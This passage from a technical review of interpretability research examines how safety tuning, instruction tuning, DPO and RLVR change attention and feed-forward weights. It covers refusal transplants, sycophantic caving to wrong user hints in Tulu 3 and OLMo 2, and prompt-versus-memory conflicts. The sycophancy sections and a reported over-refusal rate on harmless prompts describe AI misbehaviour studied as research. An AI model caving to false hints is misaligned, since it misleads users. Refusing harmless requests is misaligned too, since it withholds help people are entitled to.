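This is close to the test missing from the Llama and toxicity studies, because copying the feed-forward weights into the original model amounts to restoring the original attention weights in the tuned one. Undoing the attention changes costs 39 refusals, and undoing the feed-forward changes costs 92. The feed-forward changes matter more either way, but the attention changes are worth far more in combination with them than alone. (The fully tuned model may also have different embedding and normalisation weights, which could explain part of the remaining 39.)

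The feed-forward modules in this model have roughly seven times as many weights as the attention modules, so the result doesn't mean that each feed-forward weight matters more. Transplanting the feed-forward weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 when the attention weights were transplanted. Zong and colleagues had filtered those prompts in a similar way, so the over-refusal rate on ordinary prompts is probably much lower.

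In a second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, copying feed-forward weights again produced more refusals than copying attention weights. On three sets of 30 harmful prompts, the counts were 21, 4 and 17 for feed-forward weights and 5, 0 and 0 for attention weights. This pair consists of a base model and a safety-tuned assistant, so the difference between them probably includes general instruction tuning as well as safety tuning.

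Zong and colleagues also copied the feed-forward weights of RealSafe four layers at a time. Layers 8 to 11 of the 28 had the largest effect, with 13 refusals, while the last four layers produced 7. The differences are small (layers 20 to 23 produced 11), but they fit the possibility that changes in middle layers show up as refusal words only later.

### The weight change itself

The transplants show that feed-forward changes can produce refusal, but not how those changes make a model treat harmful and harmless requests differently. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this mainly in a transformer with 3 million parameters trained on an artificial language. Each input combined operations with symbols to apply them to, and some combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design a bomb" is harmful but "design a cycle" is not. Safety tuning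 taught the model to answer unsafe inputs with an empty token and to process safe ones as usual. The researchers compared supervised training, DPO and unlearning, which here meant training the model toward the desired answer and away from the unwanted one.

They then analysed the change $\Delta W$ in the first matrix of the feed-forward module. Any such change is a sum of rank-1 changes like those in the feed-forward adapters that were enough to teach refusal:

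$$x(W+\Delta W)=xW+\sum_i\sigma_i\,(x\cdot r_i)\,s_i^\top$$

Part $i$ responds to direction $r_i$ in the input and adds the pattern $s_i$ to the neurons' inputs, with strength $\sigma_i$. Unsafe inputs had larger components along the main directions $r_i$, while the effect on safe inputs was close to zero. The patterns $s_i$ also lay mostly outside those the old weights could produce. Safety tuning thus added a small, separate response to unsafe inputs.

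The shape of the matrix alone would put the $s_i$ largely outside the old patterns. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so the old weights can reach at most 192 of 768 dimensions, and a random vector of length 1 would have a component of about $\sqrt{1-192/768}\approx0.87$ outside them. The finding is informative because the changes from ordinary instruction tuning lay much more within the patterns the old weights could produce.

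To test causation, Jain and colleagues replaced $W$ with $W+\alpha\Delta W$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to the tuned value of 1, and then beyond it, pushed the model's internal responses to safe and unsafe inputs further apart. With supervised training, raising $\alpha$ above 1 also made the model safer without harming its performance on safe inputs.

Llama-2-7B and its chat version gave similar results, but Meta never released a version with instruction tuning and no safety tuning, so the difference between the two models reflects both kinds of training. Jain and colleagues did not analyse the changes to attention weights in either setting, so those changes could also respond selectively to unsafe inputs.

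### No separate subspace for safety

One might expect a selective change like this to occupy its own region of weight space, which developers could then protect during later training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no evidence of one in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared the weight changes from general alignment, safety tuning, training on mathematics and training on harmful answers. For two changes $A$ and $B$, they took the main directions of each as the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ and calculated

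$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B\rVert^2}{\min(k_A,k_B)}$$

where $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, it averages $\max(k_A,k_B)/d$. Two planes at right angles except for one shared direction have an overlap of 0.5, which would be remarkable in 4,096 dimensions, where chance gives 0.0005, but unremarkable in 4, where chance also gives 0.5.

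Safety tuning overlapped much more with training on mathematics than with training on harmful answers. If safety had its own subspace, safety tuning and harmful training should have overlapped most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. For the models with general alignment, the largest overlap was between mathematics and harmful training. All the overlaps were above chance, and the results were similar for a model that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned with DPO alone. They conclude that these changes share directions that are effective for learning in general.

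This need not contradict the selective change that Jain and colleagues found. The overlap formula uses the left singular vectors of the weight changes. In the usual storage format for these models, those vectors describe a change's output directions, whereas the selectivity for unsafe inputs was in the input directions. Safety tuning and mathematics training could alter the output along many of the same directions but in response to different requests.

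Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the activations for harmful prompts and mathematics problems overlap in their main directions. Linear probes can still separate harmful from harmless requests, because one direction in which they differ is enough, and that direction may account for little of the variation in the activations.

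## Following a user's wrong hint in Tulu 3 and OLMo 2

Most of the refusal experiments compare a base model with a finished assistant, so they can't show which stage of tuning caused a change. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed a simple form of sycophancy through successive stages. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and here it meant giving up a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". The study used Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, another openly documented family whose tuning ends with DPO and then RLVR.

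They conclude that base models already contain the attention heads behind this behaviour, and that tuning changes when and how strongly models use them. The evidence is fairly good, but it mostly concerns what the heads do rather than which weights changed.

### One question with and without a hint

Suppose the question is which planet is the largest, with Jupiter as option A and Saturn as option B. Gupta and colleagues ask each model twice, once without a hint and once with a hint towards a wrong option. These invented probabilities show how two checkpoints might respond:

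| | A, no hint | B, no hint | A, with hint | B, with hint | Rise in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Only checkpoint 2 switches to B, which counts as a flip. The caving rate is the share of flips among the questions a model answers correctly without the hint. Susceptibility is the average rise in the probability of the hinted option, so it also includes shifts too small to change the answer.

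Some of the experiments use a looser measure, which we call the hinted-answer rate. It is the share of hinted prompts in a fixed set for which the model chooses the hinted option, whether or not it answers correctly without the hint.

The questions come from four multiple-choice benchmarks. Some hints are suggestions from the user, and others are invented answers that the model supposedly gave earlier. A hint can also be a true but beside-the-point remark about one of the wrong options, or a worked example in which the same question has the wrong label.

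### Eight heads that pass on the hint

To find the heads involved, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching at the last token of the prompt. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the run without the hint, and ranked heads by how many flips this reversed. Patching the top eight together reversed 92% of flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. Nearly all of these flips had not been used to select the heads, although a fifth of Llama's had. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching eight heads reversed only 44% of flips, so the effect is more spread out in that model.

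The four kinds of hint largely share these heads. When the researchers selected heads using three kinds and tested them on the fourth, patching them reversed 60% to 98% of flips in the Llama and Gemma models.

They call some heads "readers" because these heads attend most to the letter of the hinted option. They call others "writers" because patching these heads has a large effect, although the heads mostly attend elsewhere. The strongest writer in Llama is head 24 in layer 17. As in the earlier patching experiments, measuring at the last token favours attention.

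All these figures come from tuned models, so they don't show that the heads had the same function before tuning. Better evidence comes from an experiment on the Llama-3.1-8B base model that changed no weights. The researchers put eight turns of ordinary dialogue, in chat format, before each question. The hinted-answer rate rose from 22% to 69%, and patching three reader heads and three writer heads undid 53% of the flips caused by the dialogue. Patching random sets of six heads undid at most 7%. Nearly all of the patching effect came from the writer heads.

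### Putting the base weights back

Gupta and colleagues tested whether putting the base weights of important heads back into a tuned model changes how often it follows hints, which the experiments on formatting instructions had not done. In the instruction-tuned Tulu 3 checkpoint, they restored the original query and output weights of three readers and three writers, in various combinations. The model gave the hinted answer 80% of the time before the change and 81% to 82% after it. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

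Tuning could have changed more than a head's query and output weights, so in Tulu the researchers also restored the key and value weights that these heads share with others and, in separate runs, one whole attention layer. Neither made much difference. Tuning probably altered these weights, but the tuned model doesn't need the changes to follow hints.

A transplant in the other direction confirmed that copying weights can change this behaviour. The researchers copied weights from the instruction-tuned checkpoint into the base model and tested both in chat format:

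| Model | Hinted-answer rate | Correct without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21% | 3% |
| With tuned feed-forward weights in layers 0 and 1 | 57% | 22% |
| With all tuned weights in layers 0 to 11 | 90% | 72% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 80% | 74% |

Copying two early feed-forward modules into the base model moved the hinted-answer rate more than halfway to the tuned model's level. This is the study's clearest sign that feed-forward weights carry part of the change. But the base model barely answered questions in chat format at first, so part of the gain may come from becoming able to answer in that format. Gupta and colleagues also don't report copying only the attention weights of the same two layers, which would show whether feed-forward weights matter specifically or any early change helps.

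### Why 200 examples are enough

Comparing models in chat format can exaggerate how much tuning increases caving, because the base model has difficulty with that format. In chat format, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct caved on 48% of questions and its base model caved on none. In plain text, which both models handle, the base model caved on 75% and the tuned model on 58%. Across six pairs of base and tuned models tested in plain text, tuning significantly lowered the caving rate in four and raised it only in OLMo-2-7B, from 33% to 43%. That rise was not significant when the researchers scored the generated text instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

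So tuning mostly carries the existing tendency to follow hints over into chat format, and this takes very little data. Gupta and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the Llama base model with about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained hints. In three runs with different examples, the hinted-answer rate in chat format reached 86% to 94%, compared with 80% for the Tulu checkpoint trained on 939,000 examples. Even with 200 coding examples, the rate reached 81% to 91%.

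The eight heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct undid 54% to 73% of the flips in the models trained on general examples, so short tuning works largely through the same heads. But the short runs didn't reproduce every effect of full instruction tuning. Without hints, these models answered 48% to 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the full checkpoint.

The adapters covered both attention and feed-forward matrices. Switching off the adapters on one kind of matrix would have shown how much each kind contributed, but the researchers merged the adapters into the base weights and didn't save them separately.

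Another of their experiments suggests that the necessary change can be simple. Using prompts without hints, they averaged the difference between the instruction-tuned and base models' residual streams at the last token in layer 12. Adding this one vector to the base model raised its hinted-answer rate to 87%, compared with 78% for the tuned model and 18% with a random vector. Any module in the earlier layers, including a feed-forward one, could have learned to produce such a vector.

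### Swapping attention patterns between DPO and RLVR

RLVR then makes models more susceptible to hints. Susceptibility rose from the DPO checkpoint to the final one in 12 of 13 tests on Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. With suggestions of varying strength, it rose by 0.075 in the 8B Tulu model and 0.074 in the 7B OLMo model. The exception was Tulu 70B, where RLVR had changed the weights, relative to their size, 45 times less than in the 8B model. Even in the 8B model the change was only about 0.07%, so a small weight change again had a visible effect.

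To find out whether attention transmits this increase, Gupta and colleagues exchanged attention patterns between the two checkpoints. A head's pattern is its set of attention shares $a_{ij}$. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt, recorded the patterns of one (the donor), and ran the other with those patterns in six layers. In these layers, each head of the receiving model computes

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{\text{donor}}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

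The swap replaces the shares for all heads and tokens in the six layers. The receiving model keeps its own values $v_j$, output weights $W_O$, feed-forward modules and all other layers.

The researchers chose the six layers directly below the lowest reader, which are layers 10 to 15 of 32 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo. Their measure $M$ is the share of the gap in susceptibility that the swap closes, similar to restoration in a weight transplant. For example, if the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.30 and the RLVR checkpoint 0.36, and the DPO checkpoint reaches 0.344 with RLVR's patterns, then $M$ is 0.73.

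When the hint was a user's suggestion, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo. The swap therefore made the DPO checkpoint more susceptible and the RLVR checkpoint less susceptible, by similar amounts. Answers to questions without hints stayed correct. The absolute effect is modest. In a related test with the same kind of hint, the gap between the checkpoints was only about 0.06, and moving 61% to 73% of such a gap changes the probability of the hinted option by about 4 percentage points.

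### The rule that Tulu failed

Replacing patterns in any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its susceptibility. Gupta and colleagues therefore required in advance that the chosen layers move more than twice as much of the gap as the strongest control set that avoided both these layers and the readers' layers. Tulu did not meet this requirement. Some random sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer, and these moved 63% to 74% of the gap.

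The researchers then drew 20 new random sets of six layers for each family, this time also avoiding layer 17. None moved as much as 30% of the gap in either direction. Further swaps in Tulu separated the layers involved:

| Layers that received the other checkpoint's patterns | RLVR towards DPO | DPO towards RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 17, with the main writer | 0.68 | 0.64 |
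| 10 to 15 and 17 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| The three readers' layers | −0.29 | −0.27 |

The failure means that the difference also shows up outside the six layers. It doesn't seem to mean that any disturbance would have the same effect. The shares for layers 10 to 15 and for layer 17 add up to about 1.4, but the two swaps together moved only 0.88, so their effects must overlap. This makes sense because the donor's pattern in layer 17 already reflects what its earlier layers did.

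The second set of controls is convincing, but it is slightly weaker evidence than if the original rule had succeeded the first time, because the researchers decided to exclude layer 17 after seeing the first results and tested the new sets on the same questions. There were also only 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo.

They repeated the swap with two other kinds of hint: an argument for a wrong option and a misleading pattern in earlier examples. The two checkpoints measurably differed in three of the four cases, and in those three the swap shifted results by 48% to 78% of the gap between them. The shift was below 30% of the gap in 45 of 48 control results.

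A second method gave a similar result for Tulu. The researchers scaled attention to the hint in one checkpoint until the readers' attention matched that in the other. Scaling it in layers 10 to 15 closed almost the whole gap between the checkpoints, while scaling it only in the three readers closed almost none. In OLMo, scaling the readers alone closed about 36% of the gap. Reader attention can therefore be a symptom of greater susceptibility without being its main cause.

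### Patterns that change without their weights

The attention-pattern swap seems to point to attention weights, but patterns also depend on the vectors that a head receives. If $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs at a token in the DPO and RLVR checkpoints, and $W_Q$ and $W_Q'$ the query weights, then the change in the query is

$$x'W_Q'-xW_Q=(x'-x)W_Q+x'(W_Q'-W_Q)$$

Part of the change in a head's query comes from earlier modules, which change the head's input, and part comes from the head's own query weights. In a head with one-number vectors, the query could rise from 2 to 3 because the input rose from 2 to 3 while the weight stayed at 1. It could also rise because the weight went from 1 to 1.5 while the input stayed at 2. If the keys are the same, both cases give the same attention pattern, so swapping in that pattern would have exactly the same effect.

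In Tulu, the donor's patterns in layers 10 to 15 depend on all the weights in layers 0 to 14, including the feed-forward weights, and on the query and key weights of layer 15. They can't depend on weights in layers 16 to 31. The swap therefore narrows down which layers contain the relevant changes, at least for the part of the gap that it moves, but it doesn't show which kind of module they are in.

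Swapping queries, keys and values separately doesn't remove this ambiguity, since each is a product of inputs and weights. Swapping the queries had the largest effect, moving the result by 46% to 57% of the gap. Swapping the keys moved it by 35% and 45% in Tulu but by less than 25% in OLMo. Swapping the values while keeping the receiving model's attention patterns moved it by 33% and 38% in Tulu, although Gupta and colleagues had expected less than 30%. So in Tulu, both where heads attend and what information they copy seem to have changed.

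To find out which weights are responsible, researchers could make two versions of the DPO checkpoint, one with RLVR's query and key weights for layers 10 to 15 and one with RLVR's feed-forward weights for layers 0 to 14, and compare how susceptible each is to wrong hints. Gupta and colleagues copied weights only between base and tuned models, not between the DPO and RLVR checkpoints.

An attention pattern can carry a change in behaviour even when no weights differ. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, compared runs of the same model with and without a misleading passage. In Llama-3, the most important head was again head 24 in layer 17. Restoring only its attention pattern from the run without the passage raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points, nearly as much as the 47 points from restoring its whole output. The head's weights were the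 same in both runs, so its pattern must have changed because its inputs did. The researchers traced those inputs to earlier heads that attend to key words in the passage.

A rank-2 change to the key weights of the most important attention heads, with everything else frozen, reduced the effect, raising accuracy on misleading prompts by 12 to 41 percentage points across four models. As with other restricted training, this shows only that key weights can hold the correction.

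A transplant of trained attention weights gives a clearer example of a change located before the heads that pass on the hint. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained models to respond in the same way with and without a hint. One method matched the residual stream between the two cases and another matched attention patterns, and both trained only attention weights. The researchers then copied these weights into the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one block of layers at a time, and measured how much of the improvement each block reproduced:

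| Attention weights copied | Matching the residual stream | Matching attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–8 | 73% | 72% |
| Layers 9–14 | 70% | 70% |
| Layers 15–18, with the heads that pass on the hint | 11% | 14% |
| Layers 19–31 | 8% | 7% |

Either of the first two blocks was enough for most of the improvement, while the block containing the heads contributed little. On the hints that still misled the model, patching those heads corrected about 68% of the errors, much as it had before training. Training seems to have weakened the signal that reaches the heads but left the heads in use. Feed-forward weights could not change during this training, so the experiment can't show whether they would have carried the improvement if they could.

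### Sycophancy heads before and after tuning

Other work also finds that the heads involved in sycophancy stay in place when behaviour changes. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied heads whose output distinguishes true from false statements. These heads persisted from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base but newer tuning, even though sycophancy fell tenfold. (For conflicts between a prompt and stored facts, Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, also found nearly the same top heads before and after DPO.)

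In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that one group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B stayed in place but became more influential, while another group did not. They separated the groups with two comparisons. In the first, the user stated a wrong opinion. In the second, the prompt contained no opinion, but the researchers swapped the letters of two options so that the correct answer had a new letter. Opinion heads, in layers 0 to 16, mattered in the first comparison. Answer-retrieval heads, from layer 17 onwards, mattered in both, which suggests that they fetch whichever answer the model is about to give.

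For each head, Chen and colleagues patched in its output from the original prompt. They measured how much of the shift between the two answers this undid, using the difference between the scores that the model gives their letters. The table shows the average over the ten strongest heads of each kind in the tuned model, and how many of the top ten the two models share:

| | Base model | Tuned model | Top ten in common |
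|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads | 0.051 | 0.116 | 7 |
| Answer-retrieval heads | 0.117 | 0.118 | 9 |

The strongest opinion heads each accounted for about 5% of the shift before tuning and 12% after it, while answer retrieval hardly changed. The increase is probably real, but it may be less than a doubling, because choosing the heads that were strongest after tuning favours those whose effect happened to grow. A line fitted through all the early heads gives an increase of only about a third. The prompts also differed in format, since the base model received plain text and the tuned model received its chat template.

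The measure is a share of the shift that an opinion causes. That share can grow while the shift shrinks, so the increase also does not mean that tuning made the model more sycophantic. In the plain-text comparison by Gupta and colleagues, this tuned model followed the user's wrong opinion less often than its base model did.

Depth may explain part of the apparent contradiction between the two studies, one of which found that restoring heads' base weights barely mattered and the other that some heads became much more influential. Three of the six heads that Gupta and colleagues list for Llama are in layers 17 to 20, where Chen and colleagues found almost no change. Opinions start to affect the last token at around layer 12, within the range where the pattern swap worked in Tulu, which has the same base model.

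The opinion heads could also have a larger effect because their input is stronger or because later modules respond more to the same output. Neither requires a change to the heads' own weights, and patching outputs can't distinguish these explanations.

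## Attention heads that weigh the prompt against stored facts

The misleading hints in Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 competed with answers the models had already learned. Pandere and Ranka studied a simpler conflict, in which the prompt states a false fact. They compared Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B with their instruct versions and concluded that tuning changes how strongly the attention heads that settle the conflict act, rather than replacing them. The evidence that the heads stay is good, but the study doesn't show that the change is in the attention weights.

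### Terse and detailed falsehoods

A terse prompt makes a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeats the start of the sentence for the model to complete. A detailed prompt adds several sentences of supposed evidence and ends with a question. Reliance on the prompt is the share of prompts for which the model gives the false answer.

| Model | Terse, base | Terse, instruct | Detailed, base | Detailed, instruct |
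|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

The instruct models repeat a falsehood from the prompt far less often when it is terse, but they still repeat a detailed one nearly every time. Most of the drop comes from prompts where they give the stored fact instead. In Gemma, the number of prompts that got neither answer rose from 0 to 48 out of 870, which accounts for only about 6 of the 50 percentage points in the drop.

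Both models in a pair received the same plain text, so a difference in prompt format can't explain the drop, though the instruct models might behave differently with their chat template. The detailed prompts repeat the false answer three to five times, so repetition may explain part of their success.

Other studies support the general pattern. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on false statements in 19 kinds of wording. Instruct models tended to accept the statements less often than base models, and models were more likely to accept a statement worded as a command, such as "Remember that...", than one worded as a report of someone else's belief. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time.

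### Replacing heads and reweighting them

In this invented example, positive numbers push towards the prompt's answer and negative ones towards the stored fact:

| Head | Base model | Tuned, reweighted | Tuned, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| B | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | +1 | −2 | −2 |

Both tuned models switch to the stored fact by the same margin. Heads A and B still determine whether the reweighted model uses the prompt or the stored fact, but heads C and D now determine this in the replaced model.

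To tell these cases apart, Pandere and Ranka listed the most important heads in each model and calculated the overlap between the lists:

$$J=\frac{|H_{\text{base}}\cap H_{\text{instruct}}|}{|H_{\text{base}}\cup H_{\text{instruct}}|}$$

The overlap $J$ is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the example, $J$ is 1 for reweighting and 0 for replacement. Two lists of ten that share eight heads contain 12 different heads, so $J=8/12\approx0.67$. With nine shared heads it is 0.82, and with seven it is 0.54. The researchers decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as replacement.

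Each head's score measured how much a small change in its output would move the model between the two answers. For the ten heads with the largest effects on terse prompts, the overlap was 0.67 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen and Gemma. A separate comparison averaged the overlap for heads that favour the prompt with the overlap for heads that favour the stored fact, and gave 0.74 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.82 in Gemma. Random lists of ten would rarely share more than one head.

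The heads overlap far more than chance would predict, but Qwen would have fallen below the 0.6 threshold in the second comparison with one fewer shared head in either of its lists. The 50 most important connections between modules also overlapped less in Qwen (0.39) than in Llama (0.61) or Gemma (0.54).

The important heads stayed in the late layers. Their median layer moved from 24 to 22 of 28 in Llama and from 32 to 31 of 36 in Qwen, and remained at 28 of 34 in Gemma. This is compatible with the earlier finding that attention to instruction verbs changed mainly in lower layers, because late heads can respond to changes in those layers.

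The evidence that tuning reweighted these heads is weaker than the evidence that it kept them. Pandere and Ranka gave each head an index based on its pull towards the prompt's answer, $c$, and towards the stored fact, $m$:

$$S=\frac{c-m}{|c|+|m|}$$

The average index moved by less than 0.05 in every family, and in one it moved slightly towards the prompt even though reliance on the prompt fell. The index can miss changes in strength because a head with pulls of 2 and 1 gets the same value as one with pulls of 4 and 2. The evidence for reweighting is therefore mostly that the heads stayed stable while behaviour changed, and changes elsewhere in the model could also explain this.

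### Ablating heads before and after tuning

Pandere and Ranka also tested whether the heads matter by replacing the outputs of five at a time with their averages. Context heads favour the prompt's answer, and memory heads favour the stored fact. The table shows the change in reliance on terse prompts:

| Model | Reliance before ablation | Without five context heads | Without five memory heads |
|---|---|---|---|
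| Llama, base | 0.675 | −0.31 | +0.08 |
| Llama, instruct | 0.263 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Qwen, base | 0.645 | −0.41 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, instruct | 0.220 | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Gemma, base | 0.870 | −0.83 | +0.10 |
| Gemma, instruct | 0.369 | −0.34 | +0.25 |

Ablating random sets of five late heads changed reliance by at most 0.03 on average. Ablating the context heads had smaller effects in the instruct models, but those models had less reliance to begin with. Ablation removed similar shares of the original reliance before and after tuning: 46% and 38% in Llama, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. The context heads therefore seem to have a similar role in both versions.

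The five memory heads explain less of the drop in reliance on the prompt. If tuning caused the drop mainly by strengthening these heads, removing them should restore most of the lost reliance. It restored about 10% in Llama, 35% in Qwen and 50% in Gemma, and removing some random sets of heads had at least as large an effect in Llama. Other memory heads or stronger recall in the feed-forward modules could account for the rest.

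### The missing feed-forward comparison

Pandere and Ranka compared individual heads but did not test feed-forward modules, which is a serious gap for a study of stored facts. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), the attention modules of an image-reading model tended to favour an image that contradicted a known fact, while its feed-forward modules often favoured the fact.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that attention and feed-forward modules also interact. They gave image-reading models a false statement about an entity, such as a celebrity or building, and then asked about that entity. When the question named the entity in words, blocking attention from the name's tokens to the false statement moved the models strongly towards the stored fact. This shift largely disappeared when the researchers also held the feed-forward outputs at those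 tokens to their values from an ordinary run. Attention to the false statement therefore works largely by suppressing feed-forward recall.

When a picture showed the entity instead, blocking attention had little effect. Paraselli and colleagues argue that the models identify a pictured entity too late for attention to suppress the recall. They didn't compare base and instruct models, so their results show how tuning could change the outcome but not whether it does.

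Suppose context heads add 3 to the score of the prompt's answer and feed-forward recall adds 2 to the score of the stored one, so the model gives the prompt's answer. If tuning raises recall from 2 to 4, the model gives the stored fact instead. The most important heads would be the same as before, and ablating context heads would still reduce reliance on the prompt in cases where the model gives the prompt's false answer. Under Pandere and Ranka's rule, this would count as reweighted heads, even though only feed-forward weights changed.

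### Heads that read a task from an instruction

Tuning has a more visible effect on the heads that detect which task an instruction describes. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used function vectors to find these heads. Adding a function vector to a model's residual stream makes the model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital.

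To build a function vector for a task, the researchers ran prompts that stated the task and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then inserted each average into a run with an uninformative prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They selected the 20 heads with the largest effects across about 50 tasks. A task's function vector was the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. The researchers did this separately for prompts with instructions and prompts with worked examples.

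In base models, the heads found only with instructions were, on average, several layers deeper than those found only with examples. In tuned models, both groups were at almost the same depth. A head can't change layers, so shallower heads must have replaced deeper ones in the instruction list. Heads that read examples showed no comparable adaptation, and the two lists shared as many heads after tuning as before (7 of 20 in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 of 20 in Llama-3.1-8B).

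Some of the turnover may come from the cut-off at 20 heads. Instructions had weaker effects spread over more heads, so small changes could reorder heads near the bottom of the list. The consistent move towards shallower layers is harder to explain this way.

In OLMo 2, instruction vectors became more effective after instruction tuning and again after DPO, but changed little in the final reinforcement-learning stage. Adding the tuned model's vectors to the base model raised accuracy substantially in OLMo 2, though not in the Llama-3.2 models. Some base models can therefore perform the task when given the right signal, just as the Llama base models could write in capitals when given the instruction direction.

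Which heads count as task heads depends on the definition. Yang and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs name the task in words, and found that 73% of them were shared between instructions and examples in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The function-vector lists for the same model shared only 4 of 20 heads. Heads chosen by another definition might therefore not show the same move to shallower layers.

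### Influence spreads across heads

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, measured how much every head contributes to a task. They trained Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OPT-6.7B on mathematics, code and reasoning tasks. For head $h$, they combined the attention shares $A_h$ with the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to those shares:

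$$\text{activation}_h=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N A_h^\top\frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial A_h}$$

A head scores highly if it attends to tokens where a small change in attention would strongly affect the loss. The pattern of scores across all heads changed within the first few training steps.

Tuning spread the influence over more heads, though a few still dominated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all heads contribute equally and close to 1 if a single head contributes nearly everything, fell from 0.50 to 0.33 in Llama, from 0.48 to 0.38 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.38 in OPT. The patterns of influence for different tasks also became less alike, which suggests that tuning made the models rely on different heads for different tasks.

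A head can gain influence even if its own weights don't change, as with the opinion heads in Llama. A more even distribution also doesn't show that the original heads stopped contributing.

### When heads stay and when others join them

Attention heads mostly keep their roles when tuning adjusts something the base model already does well. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied heads that copy requested details from long prompts. The heads' scores for this copying had a correlation above 0.8 between base models and their tuned versions, but below 0.1 between model families. The heads that pass on a user's hint were also mostly present before tuning.

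More heads join when tuning improves a skill substantially. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found 72 heads that let LLaMA-7B track which of seven boxes contains an object. They tested these heads in tuned models by replacing all other heads' outputs with averages:

| Model | Full accuracy | With only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 66% | 66% |
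| Vicuna, tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat, tuned on arithmetic with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat, fully tuned on arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Vicuna, which hardly improved, needed almost no heads beyond the original 72, but the arithmetic models' sets had grown to 175 heads, including roughly all of the original ones. Even if every original head remained, the overlap $J$ would be only $72/175\approx0.41$, well below Pandere and Ranka's threshold for high overlap. Comparing lists of ten heads can't reveal this growth, because the lists are always the same length.

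The feed-forward modules stayed active, with any changes from tuning intact, so they may partly explain why the same 72 heads scored 66% in LLaMA and 72% to 73% in the arithmetic models.

When a base model is poor at a task, fine-tuning can change the connections between its components more than the components themselves. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on arithmetic they initially did badly. Relative to its size, the set of important connections changed two to three times as fast as the set of important heads and feed-forward modules.

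The training method also affects how many heads become important and whether they stay important. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) examined small models trained on mathematical reasoning. Supervised training on worked solutions made many heads newly important, about half of them within 100 steps, and most remained important at the end. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that here rewarded correct answers, produced few such heads, and these came and went as the reward fluctuated. The new heads were mainly in middle and late layers in Qwen but in early and middle layers in Llama, so reasoning training has no single typical location even among heads.

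In a Qwen model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, about two thirds of the original heads and all the original feed-forward modules remained important. Park and colleagues counted each feed-forward module as one component but split each attention module into its heads, so this doesn't show that feed-forward modules changed less. Thousands of neurons could change roles inside a feed-forward module that still counts as the same component.
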